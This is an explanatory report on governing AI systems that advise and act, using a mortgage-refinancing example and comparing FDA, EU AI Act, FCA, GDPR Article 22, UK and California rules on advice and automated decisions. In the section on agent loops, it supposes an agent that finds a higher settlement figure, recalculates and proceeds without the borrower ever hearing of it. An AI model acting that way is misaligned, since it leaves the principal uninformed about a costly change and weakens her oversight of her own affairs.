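# Governing AI systems that advise and act: accountability, sensitive information and decision authority

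## How does a system that advises or acts differ from one that retrieves?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers who may use a system, for what purpose, under whose supervision, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Many existing rules are based on the assumption that software stores and finds information while people draw the conclusions. AI systems now draw conclusions, and some act on them. Hospitals, banks, public agencies, shops and armed forces use such systems. Controls that suit a search tool may not work well once the same product recommends a treatment or moves money. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects this change to reach ordinary customers. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes AI that will recommend actions, start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits.

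A retrieval system finds and returns existing records or passages, which the user can compare with the source. An advisory system reasons from information to a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. An agent plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or payments. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review, distinguished similarly between assistive, advisory and autonomous AI in a speech to technology firms, *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). He counted refinancing at a better rate as an advisory use. His assistive category is broader than retrieval because it includes tools that compare options and fill in forms.

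Computer systems that gave advice existed long before the language models behind most current ones. At Leeds, in England, a system that began diagnosing abdominal pain in 1971 was reportedly correct in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the clinicians. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection, applied several hundred if-then rules supplied by specialists, and proposed antibiotics and doses. It could list the rules behind a conclusion. In business, Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton wrote in 1971 of "decision support systems", software for problems that a manager could only partly reduce to a procedure. Some of these programs recommended a course of action and others only let the manager vary the assumptions in a model, but a person made the decision. Early expert systems for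 medical diagnosis count as AI under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the European Union's AI Act, because they draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

### One loan, three requests

Suppose a borrower with a fixed-rate mortgage asks her bank's app about the early repayment terms in her contract. The system finds and displays the clause, which sets a charge of 2% of the outstanding balance until the fixed period ends in three years. The answer contains nothing new, because the bank's lawyers wrote the clause, she signed it, and she can look it up in the contract herself.

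Then she asks whether she should refinance. Her balance is £200,000, her present rate is 5.5%, and the bank now offers 4.5% on a new three-year loan. Switching would cost £5,000, made up of £4,000 to leave the old loan and £1,000 in fees. The lower rate would save her about £2,000 a year, or £6,000 over three years if one ignores the slow fall in the balance, so she would come out £1,000 ahead. But if she sells the house after eighteen months, she saves only £3,000 and loses £2,000 overall, assuming either loan would carry the same charge on the sale. The right answer depends on how long she will stay and how much a loss would hurt her, and no document in the bank's files contains it, so a system that tells her what to do has added a judgement.

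Finally she tells the system to go ahead. It requests a settlement figure for the old loan and applies for the new one. Once the bank approves, it uses the new loan to pay off the old one. She now owes money on different terms, and the £5,000 is gone.

Banks already run parts of this sequence. *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) describes a navigational aid that helps customers of a Cincinnati bank find what they need in fewer steps. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the first AI agent at TD, a Canadian-American bank, gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Fetching a missing payslip is an action, but it does not determine whether the applicant gets a loan.

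### How each system produces its output

A retrieval system uses an index of which words or meanings occur in which documents. It scores passages by how well they match a query. To do this, it may count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Comparing embeddings allows it to match "leaving my loan early" with "prepayment". It then sorts the passages by score and returns the top few with their wording unchanged.

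Many advisory systems begin with the same search. They then give a large language model the retrieved passages, the question and whatever information the bank holds on the customer. The model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities learned in training. The passages constrain the answer but do not fully determine it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the relation between such an answer and any source record as "one of influence, not copy", and adds that the same question can yield different answers.

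A fluent paragraph of advice can also blur predictions, recommendations and confidence, which an organisation needs to keep separate. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) represents an advising system's output as a triple (q, u, c), where q is a set of probabilities about unknown facts, u is the proposed action and c is the system's reported confidence. For the borrower, q might give a 70% chance that she stays the full three years and a 30% chance that she sells after eighteen months. Switching then has an expected gain of £100 (0.7 × £1,000 − 0.3 × £2,000), but if the chance of staying is 65%, it has an expected loss of £50. A customer who sees only "refinance" and a high confidence score cannot tell how close the decision is. The paper's scheme uses q to update beliefs about the situation and a separate policy to evaluate u and c, and reported confidence is never enough to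 justify trust.

An agent adds a loop. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had language models alternate between written reasoning and action. The model writes a "thought" about what to do next, calls a tool, and receives the result as an "observation". This is added to the text the model uses to write its next thought. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, stresses that a result that contradicts the model's expectation can redirect the next step without outside intervention. If the settlement figure comes back £600 higher than the balance in the app because of an unpaid fee, the agent can recalculate and carry on, and the borrower may never hear of it.

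For oversight, the important boundary in that loop is between the thought and the tool call. *ReAct* defines a thought as having no effect on the external environment. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the same boundary in governance terms, saying that a model's text becomes a decision only when a planning component adopts it, and an action only when the system calls a tool with authority to change the external environment.

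The word "agent" is often used more loosely than this. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition is based on language models directing their own processes and use of tools. They propose treating agency as a matter of degree, along dimensions that include autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and interaction with an environment. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, observed that firms now call older rules-based workflows agentic although they involve little real autonomy. An organisation will learn more about what it has bought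 from a list of the tools the system can call, and what each tool can change, than from the name.

### The parties and their authority

The borrower is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The provider is the organisation that develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or offers it to its customers. These last two terms come from the EU AI Act. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the Act, a body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A bank that commissions an AI mortgage adviser and brands it can therefore be both provider and deployer. The borrower is not a deployer, because they use the system for a personal, non-professional purpose.

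Decision authority is the recognised power to decide what will be done in a given matter. In refinancing, the borrower has authority over whether to give up her old loan, and the bank has authority over whether to grant the new one. An agent has neither authority until someone delegates it, and the borrower can delegate only her own. Her "go ahead" therefore does not authorise the system to approve her application, even if the bank runs both tasks on the same software. Her choice of agent is also awkward, because the bank configured the system that acts for her and collects both the repayment charge and the interest on the new loan.

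### What changes for governance

The borrower can verify the clause by opening the contract. The system may retrieve a superseded version of the terms, or leave out an exception that appears two pages after the clause, but a customer, an auditor or a court can find the error by comparing the output with the document. There is no such document for checking "you should refinance". A reviewer can check the inputs and redo the arithmetic, but the 70% is a forecast, and the borrower decides how much weight to give a possible loss. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore ask whether retrieved material is relevant and current, and whether inferences are calibrated. A system is calibrated if about 70% of the borrowers to whom it gave a 70% chance of staying do stay. An organisation needs many cases and some years to establish that, and even a good result reveals little about whether one borrower received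 sound advice.

Advice about a person also tends to require conclusions about that person. To estimate how long the borrower will stay, the system might read her transactions and find a surveyor's fee, a deposit to a nursery in another town and a first salary payment from a new employer. Each record is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest that she has a young child and is about to move. She never told the bank this, and it may be false. Mills contrasts AI with online search on this point, since AI can combine a consumer's own data with wider knowledge to produce recommendations. In the survey for that review, 24% of those who use AI for financial services reported uploading personal data or documents. A bank can protect stored records by controlling who opens which file, but an inference is in no file until the system produces it. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an inference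 may still be personal data even if the person never supplied it. This is a harder problem for data-protection law than protecting files.

An agent can also act before the borrower has time to reconsider. Bad financial advice usually costs nothing until somebody follows it, so the borrower has a chance to ask a friend, call the bank or sleep on it. According to Mills, some of an agent's actions will be low-risk and reversible, while others affect whether a consumer gets a product at all. An agent can correct a wrong address it has entered, but it cannot by itself restore a mortgage it has paid off, and the charge for paying it off will already be due by the time the borrower reads the activity log.

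For this reason, Darapaneni and colleagues argue that governance has to extend from access control to action control. They write an agent's authority as DataAccess + InferenceRights + ToolRights + ActionRights, where the plus signs combine sets of permissions. A system that only looks up the clause needs little beyond data access, while one that refinances the mortgage needs all four. Restricting who may read a mortgage file does not limit what an agent does after reading it. Refinancing also adds data, because the new loan and the lender's credit check enter the records from which the next system will reason. The scheme is Darapaneni and colleagues' own proposal and no standard yet defines it, but it exposes a gap that an ordinary review of access permissions would miss.

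### Is the difference only one of degree?

One objection to separating retrieval from advice is that retrieval also influences people's choices. Whoever sets the ranking determines whether a borrower sees the bank's own offer first and a rival's cheaper one on the next page. A summary of a twelve-page contract omits most of the text, so the system has to select what to keep. Mills expects this influence to grow as people search through AI, because the owner of the AI layer may affect which products are visible and how choices rank. A list with one loan marked "best match for you" is close to a recommendation, whether or not it meets the legal tests for advice. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system does not separate retrieval from advice either, since it lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions together as possible outputs.

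People's willingness to use AI also seems to fall gradually as its autonomy rises. In the survey for Mills's review, 5,026 UK adults were asked about three hypothetical services. 36% would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% would use AI that takes actions but asks permission each time, and 20% would use AI that acts alone on goals set in advance.

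The objection rules out sorting whole products into the three categories. Mills describes a consumer who asks an AI agent whether they are paying too much for insurance. The agent explains the policy, compares alternatives, identifies exclusions and later switches the cover within limits that the consumer has set. That product is both a retrieval system and an agent within one conversation. The categories are useful when they describe functions. A biased ranking is then an advisory element inside a search function, and the bank should examine it as it would examine advice, by asking whose interest the order serves.

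Sorting by function also shows which check each function needs. Someone can compare a quoted clause with the contract afterwards. A recommendation needs testing across many customers and against the circumstances of the customer who receives it. Payment limits have to be in place before the system makes a payment. A bank that classes its whole app as a search tool, because it began as one, will have no test for the advice and no limit on the transfers. If it classes the whole app as an agent, it may require a manager's approval before a customer can read her own repayment clause.

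## When does the law treat information as advice?

Few statutes use the categories of retrieval, advice and agents. Lawmakers and regulators distinguish supplying information from advising in different ways, so the same output can be unregulated information under one test and regulated advice under another. A product that counts as advice needs a licence, a safety review or extra controls. In US medicine, the distinction depends largely on whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation. Under the EU AI Act, it depends on what a system is for and how far it influences a decision about a person. In UK financial law, it depends on whether a firm makes a personal recommendation or carries on some other regulated activity.

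### US medicine: can the clinician check the basis?

US law normally treats software sold for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this category. To be excluded, a program that recommends antibiotics to a hospital doctor, as MYCIN did in the 1970s, would have to meet four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding FDA guidance document, explains how the agency interprets them.

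Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between the two. The antibiotic program meets the criterion if it works from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It becomes a device if its maker has it analyse spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

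The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, which covers patient facts that clinicians would normally discuss with each other and material such as practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The third requires it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA interprets this as ruling out a specific diagnostic or treatment "output or directive" and anything meant to replace the clinician's judgement. Software meets this criterion if it gives the clinician a ranked list of three antibiotics, but not if it instructs the clinician to give one of them.

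The fourth criterion matters most for AI. It requires the maker to intend that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends telling them what the software is for, which inputs it used, how its developers built and validated the algorithm, and what is missing from the patient's data. A product that uses machine learning or a proprietary algorithm can still qualify if the explanation is adequate.

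In two of the FDA's worked examples, that explanation determines whether the software is regulated as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and rank approved treatments. The one for cancer drugs is not regulated as a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The one for depression is a device because it withholds the full reports and does not identify the closest studies. The software must make it possible for doctors to review the evidence, but nobody has to show that they actually read the studies.

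The FDA changed its reading of the third criterion in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" was a device, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) recounts. That gave the maker of an antibiotic program a reason to list a second drug even when only one made sense. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. It does not define "clinically appropriate", though in one example the alternative diagnoses are "highly improbable". Legally, a program that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion. Its maker relies on the FDA's decision not to enforce the requirements, which the agency could reverse without a change in the statute.

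The agency also moved urgency from its explanation of the third criterion to the fourth, because a clinician with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to review anything. It cites automation bias, which grows under time pressure and leads people to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. The move changes little for urgent tools. A program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours remains a device. In several worked examples, the agency still cites both criteria against urgent tools. A program like MYCIN that displayed every rule it had applied could still be a device if its maker intended it for patients who need an antibiotic within the hour.

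An industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw its 2022 guidance, and the agency refused in January 2025. Its revision a year later loosened some of the positions it had just defended, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), described the revision as clarification rather than a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for tools that analyse images or handle emergencies, but the change is substantial for a language model that gives a hospital doctor one answer in a non-urgent case.

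The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals. The guidance contains little else on the subject. It refers to older policies under which the agency leaves some low-risk software alone, and the agency promises more examples as these tools develop. One worked example is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, which does not qualify for the exclusion because its user is not a professional and the decision is urgent. The exclusion is limited to professionals because doctors, unlike most patients, have the training to reject a bad recommendation.

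### The EU AI Act: what is the system for?

The AI Act has no category for advice. It places duties on high-risk systems, including documentation, logging and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under other EU law, as some medical software does. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education, policing and the evaluation of a person's creditworthiness. Financial advice as such is not on the list. Annex III would not cover the refinancing adviser in the mortgage example as long as it only advised the borrower, but it would cover the bank's system for deciding whether to lend to her.

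Suppose, then, that a European bank uses AI on its loan applications. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where the system's purpose fits one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming payslips and bank statements by type.
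- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a letter that a loan officer has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A check for officers whose refusals have drifted away from their usual practice would fit.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating the documents in the file.

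Retrieval fits the last description well, and the Act's recitals give indexing and searching as examples. Advice fits it badly, because a recommendation is meant to influence the decision. A summary that lists the applicant's income and debts prepares for the officer's assessment. A summary that ends with "affordability doubtful" is already part of that assessment, even though the officer still signs. EU courts generally read exceptions narrowly, and a narrow reading would put the second summary outside all four.

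A further rule closes most of the remaining gap. A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever description it fits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A system probably cannot estimate whether an applicant will repay without doing this. The refinancing adviser also profiles the borrower when it estimates how long she will stay in her house, but that does not make it high-risk, because its use is not on the list.

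A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 to guide that assessment, with examples for each area. The guidelines will not bind the courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. In early December the May draft still appeared to be the latest version.

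Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the guidelines cover the four exceptions, human involvement, intended purpose and agentic systems. A developer can build an agent from several components. In the bank's case, one component might collect documents, a second extract the figures, and a third compare them with the bank's lending criteria and propose an answer. Taken separately, the first two look procedural or preparatory. But the Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, and the three together are intended to evaluate creditworthiness. If a provider could divide an agent into exempt parts, the exceptions would cover almost any high-risk system built in stages.

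Intended purpose also determines how much legal effect a disclaimer has. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. A provider might write "not for credit decisions" in its terms of use while its sales brochure recommends the product to lenders for screening applicants. The brochure is as much evidence of intended purpose as the terms are, so the disclaimer does not take the product out of the high-risk category. A disclaimer carries more weight when it is consistent with everything else the provider publishes.

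These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the bank's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bank that buys a lending system now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so the classification already matters when choosing a system.

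### UK finance: is it a personal recommendation?

In the UK, a firm needs FCA authorisation to carry on specified financial activities by way of business, and advising is one of them. Mills explains that regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, whereas guidance gives information or narrows the options without making such a recommendation. For example, explaining what an early repayment charge is counts as guidance, but telling a borrower to take the bank's new 4.5% loan, based on her balance and plans, is advice.

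A regulated activity called targeted support now sits between the two. An authorised firm may make a recommendation designed for a group of consumers with common characteristics, without fully assessing each person. For example, it might suggest a higher contribution rate to customers of a certain age with small pensions. *Agentic AI for Scaling Targeted Support* (Cummins, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes targeted support as a response to the UK's persistent advice gap, the large number of people who could use financial advice and do not get it. Targeted support covers pensions and investments, so a bank could not use it to recommend a mortgage.

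Mills uses the phrase "advice-like support" for what general-purpose language models already offer. They can make a recommendation based on one person's details, which goes further than targeted support allows an authorised firm to go, and they do so outside the FCA's remit. The phrase describes this regulatory gap and is not a legal category. Mills considers that the boundary between advice and guidance works well while AI remains a tool or a collaborator, but becomes harder to apply once AI recommends and a human decides, and harder still when AI prepares actions for a human to approve.

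The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, after asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He accepts that there are legal complications, including the condition that an activity be "by way of business", which is awkward to apply to a subscription to an assistant that also writes poems and fixes code. Mills recommended that the FCA examine the question within three to six months of July 2026, and then change its guidance, propose a new boundary to the government or make no change.

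So far the FCA has preferred to work within existing law. In October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out advocating new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for banks, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. A company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities are regulated.

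Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. This captures the FCA's main concern but oversimplifies the law, because advice is a regulated activity even if the adviser never handles the money. Suppose the borrower uses a personal agent from a start-up instead of her bank's app. When the agent explains the repayment clause, the start-up needs no authorisation. When it recommends a particular new loan, the start-up may be giving regulated advice. If the agent then applies to the lender for her, that may be credit broking, and if it pays the £4,000 charge from her account, that may be a payment service. The start-up could add these functions one at a time through software updates, and it would have to reconsider what authorisation it needs at each update.

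The FCA also expects AI providers to publish clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of financial information from their models, and to back them with operational safeguards. In the survey for the Mills Review, only around two in five people correctly identified how much protection they would have when using such tools for financial advice. Disclaimers may correct this misunderstanding, but they do not increase users' limited protection.

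### Should the boundary be wider or narrower?

Supporters of a wider boundary argue first for equal protection. If the borrower's bank recommends an unsuitable loan, she is covered by suitability rules, a senior manager answers for the system and she has an established way to complain. She may have none of these protections if a chatbot gives her the same recommendation in the same words. The difference affects many people, since about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. Authorised firms also have a commercial grievance. They told Mills that they are not allowed to offer the kind of personalised support that unregulated platforms provide. Their trade body PIMFA asked for a "level playing field", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, though an association of advisers has an obvious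 interest in stricter rules for competitors.

The argument for defining advice more narrowly is based on the people who now get no help. Only 9% of UK consumers receive regulated advice in a year. Savers hold about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, where an extra percentage point of interest would earn them £3 billion a year. Among people with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. If every assistant that discussed savings and investments needed authorisation, some providers would probably make theirs refuse, and savers would lose free explanations and still have no adviser. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a firm that specialises in investors' behaviour, doubts that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" will close the advice gap, because good advice needs a real understanding of the client.

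Both arguments depend on what people would do without the assistant and how often its mistakes cost them money. The survey for the Mills Review measured use, trust and understanding, so it cannot settle either question. The figures for idle savings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because moving cash to an account that pays more takes little beyond a comparison of rates, which a provider can offer as guidance. The benefit of cheap help and the harm from bad help are both greatest in hard cases, such as drawing down a pension or refinancing with a penalty, where the right answer depends on personal circumstances and a mistake is expensive.

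Regulators could reduce the inequality by giving authorised firms more freedom or by requiring more companies to be authorised. Mills suggests that the FCA might later adjust targeted support so that authorised firms can use AI on a more individual basis, which would expand supply without removing protection. For companies outside the boundary, the case for authorisation is strongest where the provider earns money from the choice it recommends. Mills expects referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing to develop in AI services, and a company that collects a fee when the borrower switches is in much the same position as a broker. The case is weaker for an assistant that explains a mortgage and has nothing to gain from what the borrower decides. A rule based on who gets paid would still miss some bad personal advice, so the FCA would need to collect evidence of harm.

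### Where a general-purpose assistant escapes

All three tests depend more on function and context than on technology. None exempts or covers a product just because it uses AI, although the AI Act applies only to AI systems. Under each test, an output is more likely to be regulated the closer it comes to settling what should happen to a particular person. None uses accuracy as the criterion. For example, an excellent antibiotic program is a device if its maker conceals its evidence, but even a mediocre one may not be if its maker discloses everything.

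The tests also depend, in different ways, on what the supplier intends its product to do, but a general-purpose assistant has no particular purpose until someone asks it a question. In US law, a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical use such as diagnosis or treatment. The four criteria may therefore never apply to an assistant sold for everyday writing and research, even if a patient asks it which antibiotic to take. An app advertised for answering that question would be a device, even if it gave her the same answer. The exclusion also leaves out users like her, who lack the training to review the basis of the recommendation.

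Under the AI Act, an assistant is not high-risk if its provider neither designs nor markets it for a listed use. If a bank adapts the assistant to score loan applicants, the bank takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the intended purpose. No one takes on these duties when a borrower asks the same assistant whether she is likely to get the loan. In the UK, a borrower can paste in her mortgage contract, describe her plans and receive a recommendation as specific as a broker's, but under the FCA's current position this is not regulated advice.

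The assistant loses this freedom once its maker or a deployer gives it a specific purpose. A company that advertises its assistant for diagnosing infections has declared a medical purpose, and one that lets its assistant apply for loans or make payments may need authorisation from the FCA. The effect of personalisation is less certain. The FCA acknowledges that the legal questions become harder when a model draws on personal context, and an assistant that remembers a user's salary, debts and plans from earlier conversations can give personal recommendations even if its maker has never launched a financial product.

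## When does a recommendation count as a decision?

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a mortgage and an officer confirms the refusal with one click. If the law treats the system as having made the decision, the applicant can usually find out how it reached the result, ask for a person to review it and contest the outcome. The applicant loses most of those rights if the law treats the officer as the decision-maker, because data-protection law attaches them to decisions that a machine makes alone. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, identifies two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also a compliance task in its own right. The first role gives a bank a reason to put an employee at the end of the process even if that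 employee never changes anything.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least offer human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision. The person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

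The article does not mention companies that calculate a score and leave someone else to act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a company in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA gives its business customers predictions of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and added that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score is already an automated decision when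 the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role.

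The Court also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain it but would be unable to, because banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. Companies could then avoid having to explain a decision by dividing it between them. The Court's reading closes that gap, but it also makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. National Law Review reported that the judges left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provides such an exception.

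Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the holding depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could be a decision if one bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, but only an input if another bank weighs it against income and rent. The agency cannot tell which from its own software, and the Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. Accuracy does not affect the classification either, since a bank that follows a score because it has tested it thoroughly still draws strongly on it.

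In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer missed payment. A company that relies on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did against OQ, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case.

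In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to agree. Its presidency circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's version appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained that the legislators had by then separated the AI Act amendments from the rest because of their urgent deadlines. As of May 2026, the UK had loosened its restrictions but the EU had not, according to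 the law firm Dechert in *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

### The UK: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. The UK's amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

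An organisation that acknowledges making automated decisions faces fewer restrictions in the UK than in the EU. A UK organisation may make them unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records, without meeting extra conditions, or relies on "recognised legitimate interest" as its legal basis. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A nominal reviewer therefore saves a UK employer some administration, but in the EU the same reviewer might make an otherwise prohibited process lawful.

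The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published its draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the human reviewer to assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, to be able to influence the decision, and to have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. People who only designed the system or entered the data do not count as reviewers. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

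The review must also come before the decision takes effect. If a bank sends a refusal automatically and an officer looks at it only when the applicant complains, the refusal was still solely automated. The officer's later review is the "human intervention" that the law provides as a safeguard. For this later review, European guidance that the ICO quoted in 2019 requires someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

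The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, found that most of the employers it examined believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a proper human assessment, so an employer cannot classify the process as a whole. The guidance is still a draft, but the ICO plans to use it as a basis for a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

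### California: replacing the human decision

California's rules apply to "automated decisionmaking technology" that businesses use for significant decisions about consumers, such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care decisions. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the state privacy agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). They must notify consumers before using the technology, let them opt out (with some exceptions), and explain its logic and the outcome to those who ask.

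An earlier draft of the CPPA's rules would have covered many advisory systems because it included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency changed this to "substantially replace", which means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. The *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to simplify the rules for businesses and align them more closely with other jurisdictions, and that it may revisit the definition.

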